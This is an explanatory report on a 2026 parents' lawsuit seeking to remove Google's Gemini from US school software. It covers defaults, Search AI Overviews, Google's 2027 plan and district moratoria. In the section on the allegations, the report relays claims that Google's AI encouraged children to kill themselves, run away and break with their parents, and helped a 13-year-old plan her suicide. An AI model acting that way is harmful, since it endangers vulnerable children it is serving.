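# The parents' lawsuit to remove Google's Gemini from American schools

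## The lawsuit and the products it concerns

On 1 December 2026, parents from eight American states sued Google in the federal court in Marshall, Texas, over the AI in the software it supplies to schools. They want the court to order Google to remove Gemini from its education products. Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. The parents are not asking for money. Google denies that its AI puts children or their learning at risk, and no court has ruled on any part of the dispute.

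The case concerns K-12 education, which in the United States runs from kindergarten to the end of high school, roughly ages 5 to 18. The parents allege that Google switched Gemini on across school accounts in August without telling families or school administrators (Maxwell, 2026, *Berkeley Parent Joins Fight to Keep Google's AI Out of Public School*). On 3 November, Google said it would turn off its Gemini services and its search engine by default for K-12 students until an administrator turned them on (Ingham, 2026, *Parents sue Google in Texas to strip AI features from school products*). However, a school that turns Search on has to take the AI features inside it. The parents sued four weeks after Google's announcement.

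### The parties and their lawyers

A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. It sets out what the plaintiffs (the people suing) believe happened and which laws they think the defendant broke. Nobody has tested those statements when the complaint is filed. Google has at least three weeks from formal delivery of the complaint to respond. It can answer the allegations one by one, or it can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the parents would have no legal claim even if every fact they allege were true. For now, the complaint shows what the parents accuse Google of, but it is only weak evidence that Google did those things.

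The parents' lawyers announced the suit in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). The parents are suing three companies in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, a federal trial court. Google LLC runs the search engine and supplies the school software, Alphabet Inc. is its parent company, and DeepMind Technologies Limited is the British company behind Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini.

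KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* (2026) reports that there are eight plaintiffs and that one of them, who lives in Berkeley, California, is staying anonymous to protect a child. The eight parents come from eight states, which suggests one from each. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) identifies Indiana as another of the states. Neither the lawyers' announcement nor the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) gives the other six states, the judge, the case number or the exact definition of the proposed class.

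That definition will matter because the suit is a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position if the court allows it. A federal judge must first find that the group is too large for its members to sue together in the ordinary way, that they share questions of law or fact, that the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the group's, and that they and their lawyers will represent the rest fairly. Tech Justice Law describes the suit as one for "millions of American families", but until a judge certifies the class, the case belongs only to the parents who filed it. Google could well contest certification because school districts differ in which AI features they have switched on, so some children may encounter Gemini daily and others hardly at all.

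Four legal organisations represent the parents:

- McKool Smith is a commercial trial firm with more than 130 trial lawyers and an office in Marshall. It advertises 18 jury verdicts of $100 million or more.
- Tech Justice Law combines lawsuits with policy advocacy. It helped to bring the first suits against Character AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters.
- Social Media Victims Law Center, which dates from 2021, sues technology companies under product liability, the body of law that holds makers responsible for injuries from dangerous products.
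- EdTech Law Center, which dates from 2023, sues companies that sell technology to schools, on behalf of students and their families.

The lawyers describe the case in different ways. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, calls it fundamentally a civil rights case. Matthew Bergman, the founding attorney of Social Media Victims Law Center, stresses that Google used its dominance in education to push products that were profitable and unsafe. The announcement alleges that Google knowingly sold schools defective products and used a monopoly to make schools take them. These legal theories require different proof.

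EdTech Law Center has a second suit against Google, which press reports often mention alongside this one. The centre's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes the case. The centre and another firm, Qureshi Law, filed the suit on 4 November over a 13-year-old girl. They allege that she exchanged thousands of messages a month with Google's AI on her school laptop and that it helped her plan her suicide. The claims include negligence and failure to warn, and concern the injury to one child, whereas the Marshall suit concerns what Google supplies to schools across the country. Although the two suits overlap in subject, a decision in one would not decide the other.

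### What the parents ask for and what they allege

The parents seek a declaration, which is a formal ruling on the parties' legal rights, and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys an injunction risks penalties for contempt of court.

Accounts differ on how far the requested injunction would go. According to ABC News, the parents want an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, and the lawyers' announcement likewise mentions disabling the AI features. Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that Google would have to either remove Gemini or let schools and parents control whether students interact with AI. Maxwell also presents the request as a choice. Focal News' *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom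 AI* (2026) gives a more detailed and milder list of requests: that Gemini be off by default on school devices, that administrators be able to turn off the AI in Search, and that independent evaluators check the products' safety every six months. The Focal News article follows KQED's closely, so its list deserves some caution.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since plaintiffs routinely ask for a strong remedy and for weaker ones in case the judge refuses it. Removal would take Gemini away even from districts that want it, but the weaker remedies would leave the decision to each district's administrators and would not by themselves give parents any say.

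The lawyers allege seven kinds of harm: physical, psychological, privacy, economic, sociocultural, political and "self-actualization", presumably meaning damage to a child's growth into an independent person. As Ingham notes, they allege these harms to an entire generation of children. Courts are used to examining psychological injuries through medical evidence and the misuse of children's data through company records. It is much less clear what would prove a political harm to a ten-year-old, and the announcement gives no example.

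In a passage quoted by Claims Journal, the parents allege that Google's AI products have encouraged children to kill themselves, run away from home and break with their parents. They also allege that the AI stunts learning by doing students' work for them. In *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports their claim that Google's place in schools gives it "sweeping access" to students' personal information.

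The parents' lawyers say that Google has concentrated on schools since 2012 in order to turn children into lifelong customers, and that it neglected safety in its race with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They argue that Google's products became hard for schools to do without, that Google then added AI which schools could not practically refuse, and that children were harmed as a result. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For instance, Google's large share of the school market is easy to document, but it doesn't show whether Gemini has hurt anyone.

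### Google's reply

Google has not yet answered in court. Its spokesperson José Castañeda said that the company would review the claims and that it works with experts in child development and education on tools "designed to support classroom learning—not maximize screen time or engagement". Rogelberg prints a longer version of the statement, in which Google adds that it lets schools and educators control classroom technology, including by managing access and setting "digital curfews", and that it aims to build students' understanding and critical thinking. A spokesperson also told Rogelberg that Google works with medical experts to test its models before release, including how they direct users to help in a crisis.

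Google's reply addresses some of the accusations more directly than others. Its description of safety testing is relevant but includes no results. It points to the controls schools have, but the parents complain partly that they themselves have no say. Curfews and access settings also don't address the complaint about Search. Google has responded to that separately, saying that AI is now too deeply integrated into its search engine to separate the two.

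### The products

Much of the argument turns on which product a student is using, and the names are easy to confuse.

Students usually work on Chromebooks, low-cost laptops that run Google's operating system and are used mostly through a web browser. Companies such as Acer, HP and Lenovo make most of them. Students sign in with managed accounts, which are Google accounts that the school or district creates and controls. An administrator decides which services students can open with these accounts, either across the whole district or for particular groups. A parent who objects to a feature therefore has to persuade the school to change the setting.

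The account gives access to Google Workspace for Education, a package of school software that includes Docs for writing, Drive for storing files, and Google Classroom, which teachers use to set, collect and mark work. In a school that runs its assignments through Classroom, students cannot hand in homework without using Google's software, which is one reason the parents describe the AI features as compulsory.

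Students can meet Google's AI in several places:

- The Gemini app is the chatbot. The student types a question or a request, receives a written answer and can carry on the conversation.
- The Gemini tab is Gemini's place inside Google Classroom, next to the student's assignments.
- Guided Learning is a setting in which the AI leads a student through a problem in steps instead of giving the answer.
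- An AI Overview is a summary, written by AI, that appears above the links on a Google Search results page. The student does not have to ask for it.
- AI Mode is a separate tab of Google Search in which the user converses with an AI, much as in the Gemini app.

A school can block the Gemini app by name, but students can also get AI answers through Google Search, and families may not know this. Maxwell recounts that the Berkeley parent told KQED the school district had assured families that students could not open the Gemini website, but had not explained that they could still get AI answers through Search. AI Mode also runs on Gemini models, according to EdTech Law Center.

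The scope of the order that the parents want depends on whether "Gemini" means the chatbot alone or every feature that uses the Gemini models. An order against the chatbot would leave AI Overview and AI Mode in place wherever students have Google Search, but an order against the models would also apply to Search, the one product from which Google says it cannot remove the AI.

### How far Google reaches into schools

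Coverage of the lawsuit repeatedly says that more than 150 million people use Google's products in schools worldwide. ABC News, citing the lawsuit, describes them as students, while Rogelberg, also citing the plaintiffs, describes them as "students and educators". Google's own count of 150 million is for users of Classroom, including teachers, so Rogelberg's description is probably right and the number of students somewhat lower. Because the figure is worldwide, the American families the parents want to represent account for only part of it.

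ABC News reports that about 80% of US classrooms use Chromebooks, a number Maxwell attributes to the lawsuit. Focal News instead gives 80% as the share of American schools that provide Chromebooks to students. These claims are not equivalent, because a school can provide Chromebooks without using them in every classroom, and neither implies that 80% of students have one. According to Rogelberg, Chromebooks made up more than half of the digital devices that students used by 2017, an older measure that is closer to market share. The Chromebook market also depends on schools, since education accounts for about 60% of it globally.

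All these numbers are for Google's laptops and school software. They do not measure how many American students have used Gemini, AI Overview or AI Mode through a school account, which would indicate how many children the alleged harms could have reached.

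## Whether schools can refuse Google's AI

The parents' lawyers call the AI in Google's school software compulsory, whereas Google says that schools control it. Both sides can point to real settings, because "compulsory" can mean several things:

- A feature is on by default. The default is the state of a feature, on or off, before an administrator changes it. A school can refuse such a feature, but somebody has to notice it and find the setting.
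- A feature has no off switch. A school that uses the product gets the feature with it.
- A school can refuse a feature only by giving up something else. How much pressure this puts on the school depends on how badly it needs the other thing.

The Gemini tab in Google Classroom has been on by default since August 2026. Schools cannot turn off the AI answers in Google Search. Under a plan Google announced on 3 November, schools will be able to refuse those answers from early 2027, but only by giving up Google Search.

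### How Gemini reached student accounts

Google let teenagers use its chatbot on personal accounts from November 2023 but kept it off school accounts while building more privacy controls. In June 2024 Google made the chatbot available on school accounts to American students aged 13 and over, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom*. Administrators could enable or disable it for their schools.

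In 2025 Google opened the Gemini app to school users of every age, according to Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers*. It also told schools that it would turn on Gemini and NotebookLM unless they opted out by 1 August 2025. (NotebookLM, now called Gemini Notebook, answers questions about documents the user supplies.) The notice appears in *Google Workspace for K-12*, a web page from LHRIC, a technology service for schools in New York State. But Google didn't follow through at the time, according to Robbie Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Torney heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children.

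Google went further in August 2026, when it began turning on Gemini in Classroom for students of all ages. It started with the web version on 10 August and followed with mobile devices on 17 August, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026). Students in the affected districts found a new Gemini tab in Classroom. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reported that they could use it to turn course materials into flashcards and practice quizzes, get help with mathematics and writing, and generate images.

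The August change did not reach every school. According to Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, students see the tab only if their district has turned on the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook or both. Gemini in Classroom also stayed off for students under 18 in districts that had already turned it off for them. The parents allege that Google switched Gemini on across school accounts. That is too broad if they mean all accounts, but it fits districts that had approved one of the tools and then found Gemini inside Classroom as well.

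An administrator who knows about the tab can easily turn it off. In the Gemini settings of Google's Admin console, the administrator selects feature access in Classroom and chooses "Off", either for the whole district or for particular groups, such as the elementary schools. The change can take up to 24 hours.

Schools find it harder to learn of a change in time and to decide on a policy. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that staff normally have time to weigh a new tool before students get it, but that in August districts had to decide almost immediately. Tammy Wincup, whose company Securly sells online safety services to schools, said that administrators were playing "whack-a-mole" because Gemini is available on several platforms. Districts that missed the change or were still debating it had in effect accepted it.

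### Whether schools had notice

Google says it gave schools time to prepare by announcing the change in a blog post in June, and that administrators can turn Gemini off whenever they want. Brittany Mennuti, the product lead for Google Classroom, published the post, *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026), on 25 June. The switch came 46 days later, and most of those days fell in the American summer holidays.

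The post is mostly about activities that a teacher sets up. Teachers would be able to create study guides and quiz practice, choose which class materials the AI draws on, and track students' progress. Mennuti does not mention that Gemini in Classroom would be on by default for students under 18. The post links to a separate launch guide covering everything Google was announcing, which may have included the default. An administrator who read only the post would have expected AI that teachers assign and had no particular reason to check a setting before term began.

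Some of the people responsible for school technology missed the notice. Derek Moore, the chief technology officer of the Palo Alto school district in California, complained of feeling like "the last to know" about Google's AI changes, according to SmarterArticles. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, told Jiang that he had learned of the change from a news story. A few complaints can't show how many districts missed the notice, but it should have reached a chief technology officer.

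### Who had Gemini before August 2026

News reports disagree about how much access students had to Gemini before August. Ortutay (2026) wrote in an Associated Press story, *Google will cut off search access for students*, that until August Google had allowed Gemini to be turned on only for students aged 18 or older. That can't be right if Google opened Gemini on school accounts to 13-year-olds in 2024 and to everyone in 2025. Jiang also reports the age limit, but adds that some K-12 students already had limited access to Gemini through Google's school software.

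Google's pages resolve most of the conflict, because they treat the Gemini app and Gemini in Classroom as separate services, each with its own on/off setting. The age limit of 18 belonged to Gemini in Classroom. LHRIC's copy of the 2025 notice applies the limit to that service alone and describes a plan to turn on the Gemini app. Mennuti's post also describes teachers locking students' screens to the chatbot's Guided Learning mode during class, which would make little sense if only adults could use Gemini. Mennuti notes in a footnote that one feature, which connects Gemini to a user's Classroom data, is restricted to people over 18.

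Torney also says that under the old rule, Gemini in Classroom was on by default only for students aged 18 and over. That excluded nearly all schoolchildren, because Google treats every user at a primary or secondary school as under 18 unless an administrator identifies them as older.

Before August, younger students could use the Gemini app if their district allowed it, but they did not get Gemini inside Classroom by default. The August change was therefore smaller than the Associated Press story implies. This doesn't obviously help Google, since it also means some children had been using the chatbot at school for much longer than a few months.

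### What other companies do

Google's August default was unusual among the large AI companies. Jiang compared their policies in September 2026:

- Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, arrives switched off on elementary and secondary student accounts. An administrator can turn it on for students who are at least 13, and younger students cannot have it.
- OpenAI offers teachers a free workspace that excludes students. It also released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, but that runs on personal accounts and not on accounts that a district controls.
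- Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot, Claude, and limits its classroom product to teachers.

Microsoft is the most useful comparison because, like Google, it supplies schools with accounts and everyday software as well as AI. Microsoft provides its Copilot chatbot only to schools that ask for it. Google plans to do the same with Gemini in 2027, though it would still let administrators turn Gemini on for children under 13.

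OpenAI and Anthropic are less useful comparisons, because a company that keeps minors off its school product has no default to set for them, and schools have no control over a teenager's personal ChatGPT account. Jiang's comparison also covers only chatbots, not Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so it doesn't show whether Google's treatment of Search is unusual.

### Search before 2027

Google gives schools no way to turn off AI Overview or AI Mode, although they can turn off the Gemini tab. The Admin console has a switch for a service called "Search and Assistant", but according to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, it only controls whether people use Search with their school accounts. When the service is off, students can still search as if they had signed out and still get AI Overviews.

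Google's other controls don't remove AI answers from Search either. SafeSearch, which schools can enforce, filters explicit images and text. Parents who supervise a child's personal account can turn off the Gemini app, but the documented controls for the child's Search account include no way to remove AI answers and keep the ordinary results (eWeek, *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*). A school could block Google's search engine entirely or use another company's software to hide the AI answers, as Los Angeles reportedly does for AI Overviews (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*).

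When the parents sued, a school that had turned off the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and the Gemini tab would still have had students reading AI answers whenever they used Google Search, unless it blocked those answers by some means outside Google's own controls. This was the strongest support for the word "compulsory" at the time.

### The plan for 2027

Google's education chief announced the new policy on 3 November in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be "entirely off" for K-12 student accounts until administrators turn them on, as quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). Phillips wrote that Google had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and promised more details in the coming months. Most reports give the start date as early 2027, and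 LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026) specifies January. Until then, the August defaults remain in place.

Ortutay reports that schools will be able to turn each tool on or off individually. If so, a district can refuse the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and the Gemini tab and still have Search. But it has to accept the AI inside Search, so a district that wants no generative AI at all has to do without the search engine. Some coverage gives the impression that schools will lose Search as a punishment for refusing Gemini. For example, McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, wrote that schools restricting Google's AI tools would also lose access to Search.

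*How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) reports that Search itself will come in two versions, one with AI Overviews and open-ended AI chat and another that replaces the chat with Guided Learning. Ross, a veteran promoter of educational technology, advises districts to confirm these options before planning around them. Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026) also reports two versions, both with AI.

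| Product | State from early 2027 | What a district can choose | What it loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Off | On or off | The chatbot |
| Gemini Notebook | Off | On or off | The notebook tool |
| Gemini in Classroom | Off | On or off | The Gemini tab |
| Google Search | Off | On with AI Overviews and AI chat, on with Guided Learning, or off | Google Search on managed accounts |
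| Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive | Still available | No change under this plan | Not applicable |

The last row shows a limit on what districts lose by refusing the AI. Ross explains that their teachers and students will keep Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive. The product they could lose is the search engine. Ortutay writes that schools can't turn off AI altogether if they want to use Google products, which is too broad if Ross is right.

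### A district that wants Search without generated answers

Suppose a district wants its students to search Google and get a list of links, with no AI-written text. In early 2027 its administrator opens the Admin console and finds all four services off. The administrator can leave the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and the Gemini tab off, since the district doesn't want them.

That leaves Search, and none of the settings produces what the district is after:

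- If the administrator leaves Search off, students who try to use it will see a message telling them it is unavailable.
- If the administrator turns on the version with AI Overviews, a student who looks up the causes of the First World War may get an AI summary above the links, and can go on to ask the AI more questions.
- If the administrator turns on the Guided Learning version, a student who pastes in a physics problem will get prompts that lead through it step by step. This may well be better for learning than an instant answer, but the AI is still writing the prompts.

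Google has not yet said publicly whether the Guided Learning version would still show AI Overviews for searches unrelated to homework. It planned to start testing Guided Learning in Search at selected American schools in November and to expand after hearing from teachers, so the design could change.

The district could turn Search on and hide the AI answers with outside software, as long as the software keeps working when Google changes its pages. Or it could send students to another search engine, as Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, has urged schools to do. Ross agrees that alternatives exist but says districts would have to check each one's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with their systems. Chicago's schools have told Google they would rather lose Search than accept the AI, according to TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search*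 (2026).

Even a complete refusal would cover only managed accounts. A school can decide what it supplies to children and what it builds lessons around, but not whether they use AI. A student with a phone and a personal account could still use Google's AI at lunch, and Martin, the Ohio principal, told Jiang that nearly all his students could already reach Gemini that way.

### More choice or less

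Google described the plan in a social media post as "more choice, not less", according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*. This is clearly true for the Gemini tools, at least compared with August, because a school that does nothing will no longer get the tab. Google also has a reasonable argument about Search. Schools currently have to accept Search with AI answers or block the site themselves. Under the plan, they would gain an off switch for Search and a version built around Guided Learning. They still would not have the option many critics want, which is Search without AI.

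But the plan also means that a school that does nothing will lose Search in 2027, whereas today it would keep it. Most districts will presumably want their students to have Search, so an administrator will have to turn it back on and accept the AI with it. Google could then say that the school had explicitly chosen the AI, even if the school only wanted its search engine back.

This is especially awkward for districts that have temporarily halted students' use of generative AI, as New York City has for public schools through eighth grade. Until now, AI Overviews have appeared in Search without district approval. Under the new plan, an administrator would have to approve them to restore Search, which might break the district's own rule. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage" and said the timing was no coincidence,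 according to Merod. Google announced the plan two months after New York and Los Angeles restricted students' use of AI. That timing is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of motive because the company was also under pressure to reverse its August default.

I think "forced" AI is too strong a term for a district that could switch search engines over a weekend, and too weak for one whose lessons and filters all depend on Google.

 

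### Why Google says it cannot separate them

TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’* takes its title from Google's reason for offering no AI-free version. Google is only describing a technical limit if removing the AI would break the search engine. But if Google could remove the AI and prefers not to, it is choosing to make schools that refuse the AI give up Search as well. The difference matters under tying law, which limits when a company can supply one product only to customers who take another.

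Search engines have long used machine learning to interpret queries and rank results, and removing it might well ruin the product. But the districts object to text that an AI writes for students. A school could accept AI in the ranking and still want the summary and the chat removed, so anyone making the integration argument has to explain why Google can't remove those.

There are several reasons to doubt that it can't:

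- Google used to keep them apart for children. Users under 18 once had no access to Search Generative Experience, the experimental forerunner of AI Overviews, according to Michigan Tech's *Google Workspace restrictions for minors*, a university's help page on its Google accounts.
- Ordinary results still exist. When Google redesigned its search box in May 2026, it promised to leave room for them, as reported in TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you’ll only get AI*.
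- Outside software can reportedly hide AI Overviews in Los Angeles without Google's help. TechRadar makes the related point that a switch to show or hide them shouldn't be very difficult.

The old restriction on users under 18 is good evidence that Google once had a working search engine for minors without generated answers. It is weaker evidence that Google could offer one in 2026, because the AI feature was then an experiment added to Search, and Google has since made AI a much larger part of the product. Hiding a summary is also easier than maintaining a separate version of Search for millions of students. Google would have to test that version and keep it working each time it changed the main one.

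Cost may be a large part of the explanation. José Antonio Bowen, a former college president who advises on classroom technology, told Rogelberg that integrating AI across products was surely reducing Google's internal costs. This is an outsider's guess, but it would explain why Google might not want to build an AI-free Search for schools even if it could. Ross points out that integration explains why Google bundles generative AI with Search, but doesn't show that a version without it is technically impossible. Google's engineers know how much work it would take, and the parents' lawyers can question them under oath if the case gets far enough.

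## What school districts have done

Some school districts have restricted students' use of Google's AI without waiting for Google or a court to act. In September 2026, the country's two largest districts, New York City and Los Angeles, each announced a moratorium on students' use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. In November, Los Angeles also removed AI Overview from Google Search on students' devices, although Google provides no setting for doing so. Other districts have let students use Gemini and would lose that option if the parents won.

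### The moratoria in New York and Los Angeles

The Los Angeles ban on generative AI applies to every grade. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026), published by the Associated Press in November, reported this, and a Los Angeles spokesperson confirmed to K-12 Dive, a trade publication, that the district had restricted all students' access for the school year. An earlier Associated Press article, written by Ortutay and dated 3 November, said that both cities had banned generative AI in elementary and middle schools.

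New York City's moratorium bars schools from using software that puts generative AI in front of students from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the school system, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

The moratorium doesn't cover high school students, but most of them can do little more with AI at school than the students it covers. The city prohibits companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade. It also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services for all students, according to Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*. Some high school classes will try five AI teaching tools, none of them Google's, under a teacher's supervision. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* recommends how long students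 should spend on each, such as 15 minutes a week on Quill, a reading and writing tool, and 20 minutes on Edia, which coaches them in math. At most 50,000 students, roughly 17% of the city's high school students, can take part, according to Route Fifty's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). The rest get two 45-minute lessons a year about AI, and some can use it in supervised career courses.

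The city makes exceptions for students with disabilities, who keep the assistive technology their education plans require, and for students learning English. Teachers can use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or decide whether a student moves up a year.

The Los Angeles moratorium bars about 378,000 students from using generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Before the moratorium, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson in "digital citizenship". Teachers can still use AI on district devices.

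*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators imposed the Los Angeles moratorium on their own authority. They were following the spirit of the school board's June vote to limit screen time, which had set no limits on AI. Board members learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting on 2 September, as did parents who had come to demand one. No board member quoted in the article objected to the policy itself, although Nick Melvoin expressed "some discomfort" that it hadn't come from the board.

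Both districts gave precautionary reasons. New York's schools say generative AI can produce inaccurate or biased information, make it easier for students to skip the thinking, and get in the way of human interaction and hands-on learning. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had never seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit, according to the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The Los Angeles spokesperson said the restrictions would last while the district reviewed how to use AI in teaching and what safeguards it needed. These are reasonable grounds for a pause, but the moratoria are weak evidence that Gemini has harmed anyone.

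Hidalgo writes that New York's first AI guidelines, from March, restricted nothing, and credits organised parents with forcing the change. Advocates had asked for two years. Mamdani said the city would study the results of one year and then decide whether to extend or amend the policy. A coalition that includes students, teachers and parents is due to make recommendations in April 2027.

The two districts' current policies could be short-lived, since both have reconsidered AI restrictions before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it the following month, but by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

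### What a moratorium can block

Banning generative AI is harder than blocking a list of chatbots. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, says it may be impossible to turn the technology off for a whole school. Some presentation software uses it to suggest layouts, and some translation and read-aloud tools depend on it. Lee thinks a district that announces a ban probably means to block chatbots and tools that write students' essays or solve math problems. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, called it "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. They could both be right, since a district can block the tools it is most worried about without blocking every use of AI.

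New York dropped more than 38 classroom programs or disabled the AI in them. When a reporter at the press conference asked whether this included Gemini, Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, said the city would turn off the AI in a product where possible and otherwise remove the product. She didn't mention Gemini in her reply, but the AI Moratorium Coalition, which had campaigned for the two-year halt, said the city was disabling it as well, according to K-12 Dive.

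Read literally, Brady's rule would take Google Search out of New York's elementary and middle schools, because Google offers no way to turn off the AI in it. But Brady spoke two months before Google announced its plan for Search in 2027, and the city may decide that hiding the AI answers is enough.

### How Los Angeles took AI answers out of Search

At the start of the school year, the Los Angeles school district disabled AI Mode in Google Search on students' school-issued devices but kept it for teachers and other staff. It left AI Overview on. In September, Klein reported that the district was telling students not to interact with the AI summaries, which is an imperfect solution because it is hard to "unsee" an answer.

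On Friday 13 November, members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a group that campaigns for limits on classroom technology, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. AI Overview was gone by Monday, but the district made no announcement, so the group asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens. The district then confirmed the change and said it had suspended the feature temporarily to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe".

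The district hasn't explained publicly how it did this. Its statement mentioned third-party tools, and Ortutay and colleagues think it probably used one. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) draws the same conclusion. The district may have used Lightspeed, the web filter that, according to Dale, already stops students on district Chromebooks from opening any site or app categorised as an AI tool.

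A filter can block AI Mode and leave the rest of Search working because AI Mode opens as its own page. An AI Overview shares a page with the ordinary links, so blocking that page would remove both. To remove only the summary, software has to alter the page, for example through a browser extension that hides the summary. TechSpot points out that such workarounds depend on how Google structures its results pages. If Google changed the layout, the summaries could come back until somebody updated the software.

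Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly developed its own plug-ins to remove the summaries. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many districts have stopped students from conversing with the AI in Google Search on school devices. Districts without programmers can buy a tool, such as the one xFanatical advertises for blocking AI Overviews. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) describes software companies as competing to give districts a workaround.

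Los Angeles has shown that students can use Google Search without seeing an AI Overview. This contradicts Google's position if Google means that ordinary results cannot appear without the summary, but not if Google is making a narrower claim about how its own systems work. The Los Angeles software probably acts on the student's device or the district's network, so Google may still be generating and sending each summary, which the software then hides.

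In November, Ortutay and colleagues report, hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools switch off the AI and keep the rest of Search. They said that Google should listen to its users and that its policy made the company look as if it were punishing schools. The petition suggests that the signatories thought the change was feasible, though it would be stronger evidence if they were known to be engineers who work on Search.

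The Los Angeles case also complicates the parents' claim that the AI is compulsory, because the district objected to AI Overview and removed it, apparently over a weekend. However, the district seems to have needed another company's software, which it will have to keep working. Small districts may not have anyone assigned to monitor such software for failures.

### Protest and the option of leaving Google Search

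Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles schools, told a board committee in November that the district saw Google's changes as "a deeper embedding of AI into the education suite". He added, to applause, that the district was not bound to Google's products if the changes conflicted with its priorities. He said it could change the default search engine "literally overnight".

Chicago's schools have told Google that they would rather lose Search than accept the AI. On 11 November, students, teachers and parents protested against the new policy across from a Google office in the city. According to a photograph caption in Education Week's version of the ABC News story, they objected that Google was requiring schools to enable "features like AI Overview and Gemini" to get Search. That is wrong about the Gemini app and the Gemini tab, which schools will be able to refuse separately.

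Ortutay and colleagues report that districts are considering other search engines, and that some are considering dropping Google's products entirely. Leaving Google entirely would mean replacing Classroom, Docs and perhaps the Chromebooks. But the default search engine is just the one the browser uses when a student types a question into the address bar, and Kelanic is surely right that an administrator can change it overnight.

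The work around that setting would take longer:

- **Filtering.** Students could still visit Google's site unless the district blocked it. The district would also have to check that its filter can screen out explicit results on the new search engine, and whether the new one has AI answers of its own.
- **Privacy review.** In New York, the school system must approve any tool before students use it, and the supplier must sign an agreement about how it will handle their information. Other districts have their own rules.
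- **Staff time.** Technicians would have to test the replacement with the district's other software, and teachers would have to revise lessons and instructions that refer to Google.

None of this looks prohibitive for a district the size of Los Angeles. The work would be a larger share of the workload in a district with one or two technicians, though that district would also have fewer devices and lessons to change. Most schools could probably switch search engines, but doing so in the middle of a school year would be inconvenient.

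### Schools that want Gemini

Less is known about districts that are content with Gemini, because they have had less reason to speak publicly. Every district that got the Gemini tab in August had already accepted at least one of Google's AI tools for its students, which suggests some openness to the technology, though not necessarily to a chatbot inside Classroom for students of every age.

Google argues that the tab bases its help on the student's own course materials and on effective teaching practices. Educators who favour access tend to argue instead that students will use AI anyway and should learn to do so with a teacher. Shameka Joyner, an elementary school principal in Cumberland County, North Carolina, told Jiang that the district had trained its principals, counsellors and teachers in AI over the summer. Joyner thinks that decisions about access should consider a child's cognitive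 ability and academic skills as well as age. A district can make such distinctions only if it has the tool. Joyner worries, though, that teachers could lose their creativity and professional judgement.

Many teachers share the worry about students. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work. More than half said their school had given them no guidance on handling it, which may be part of the problem.

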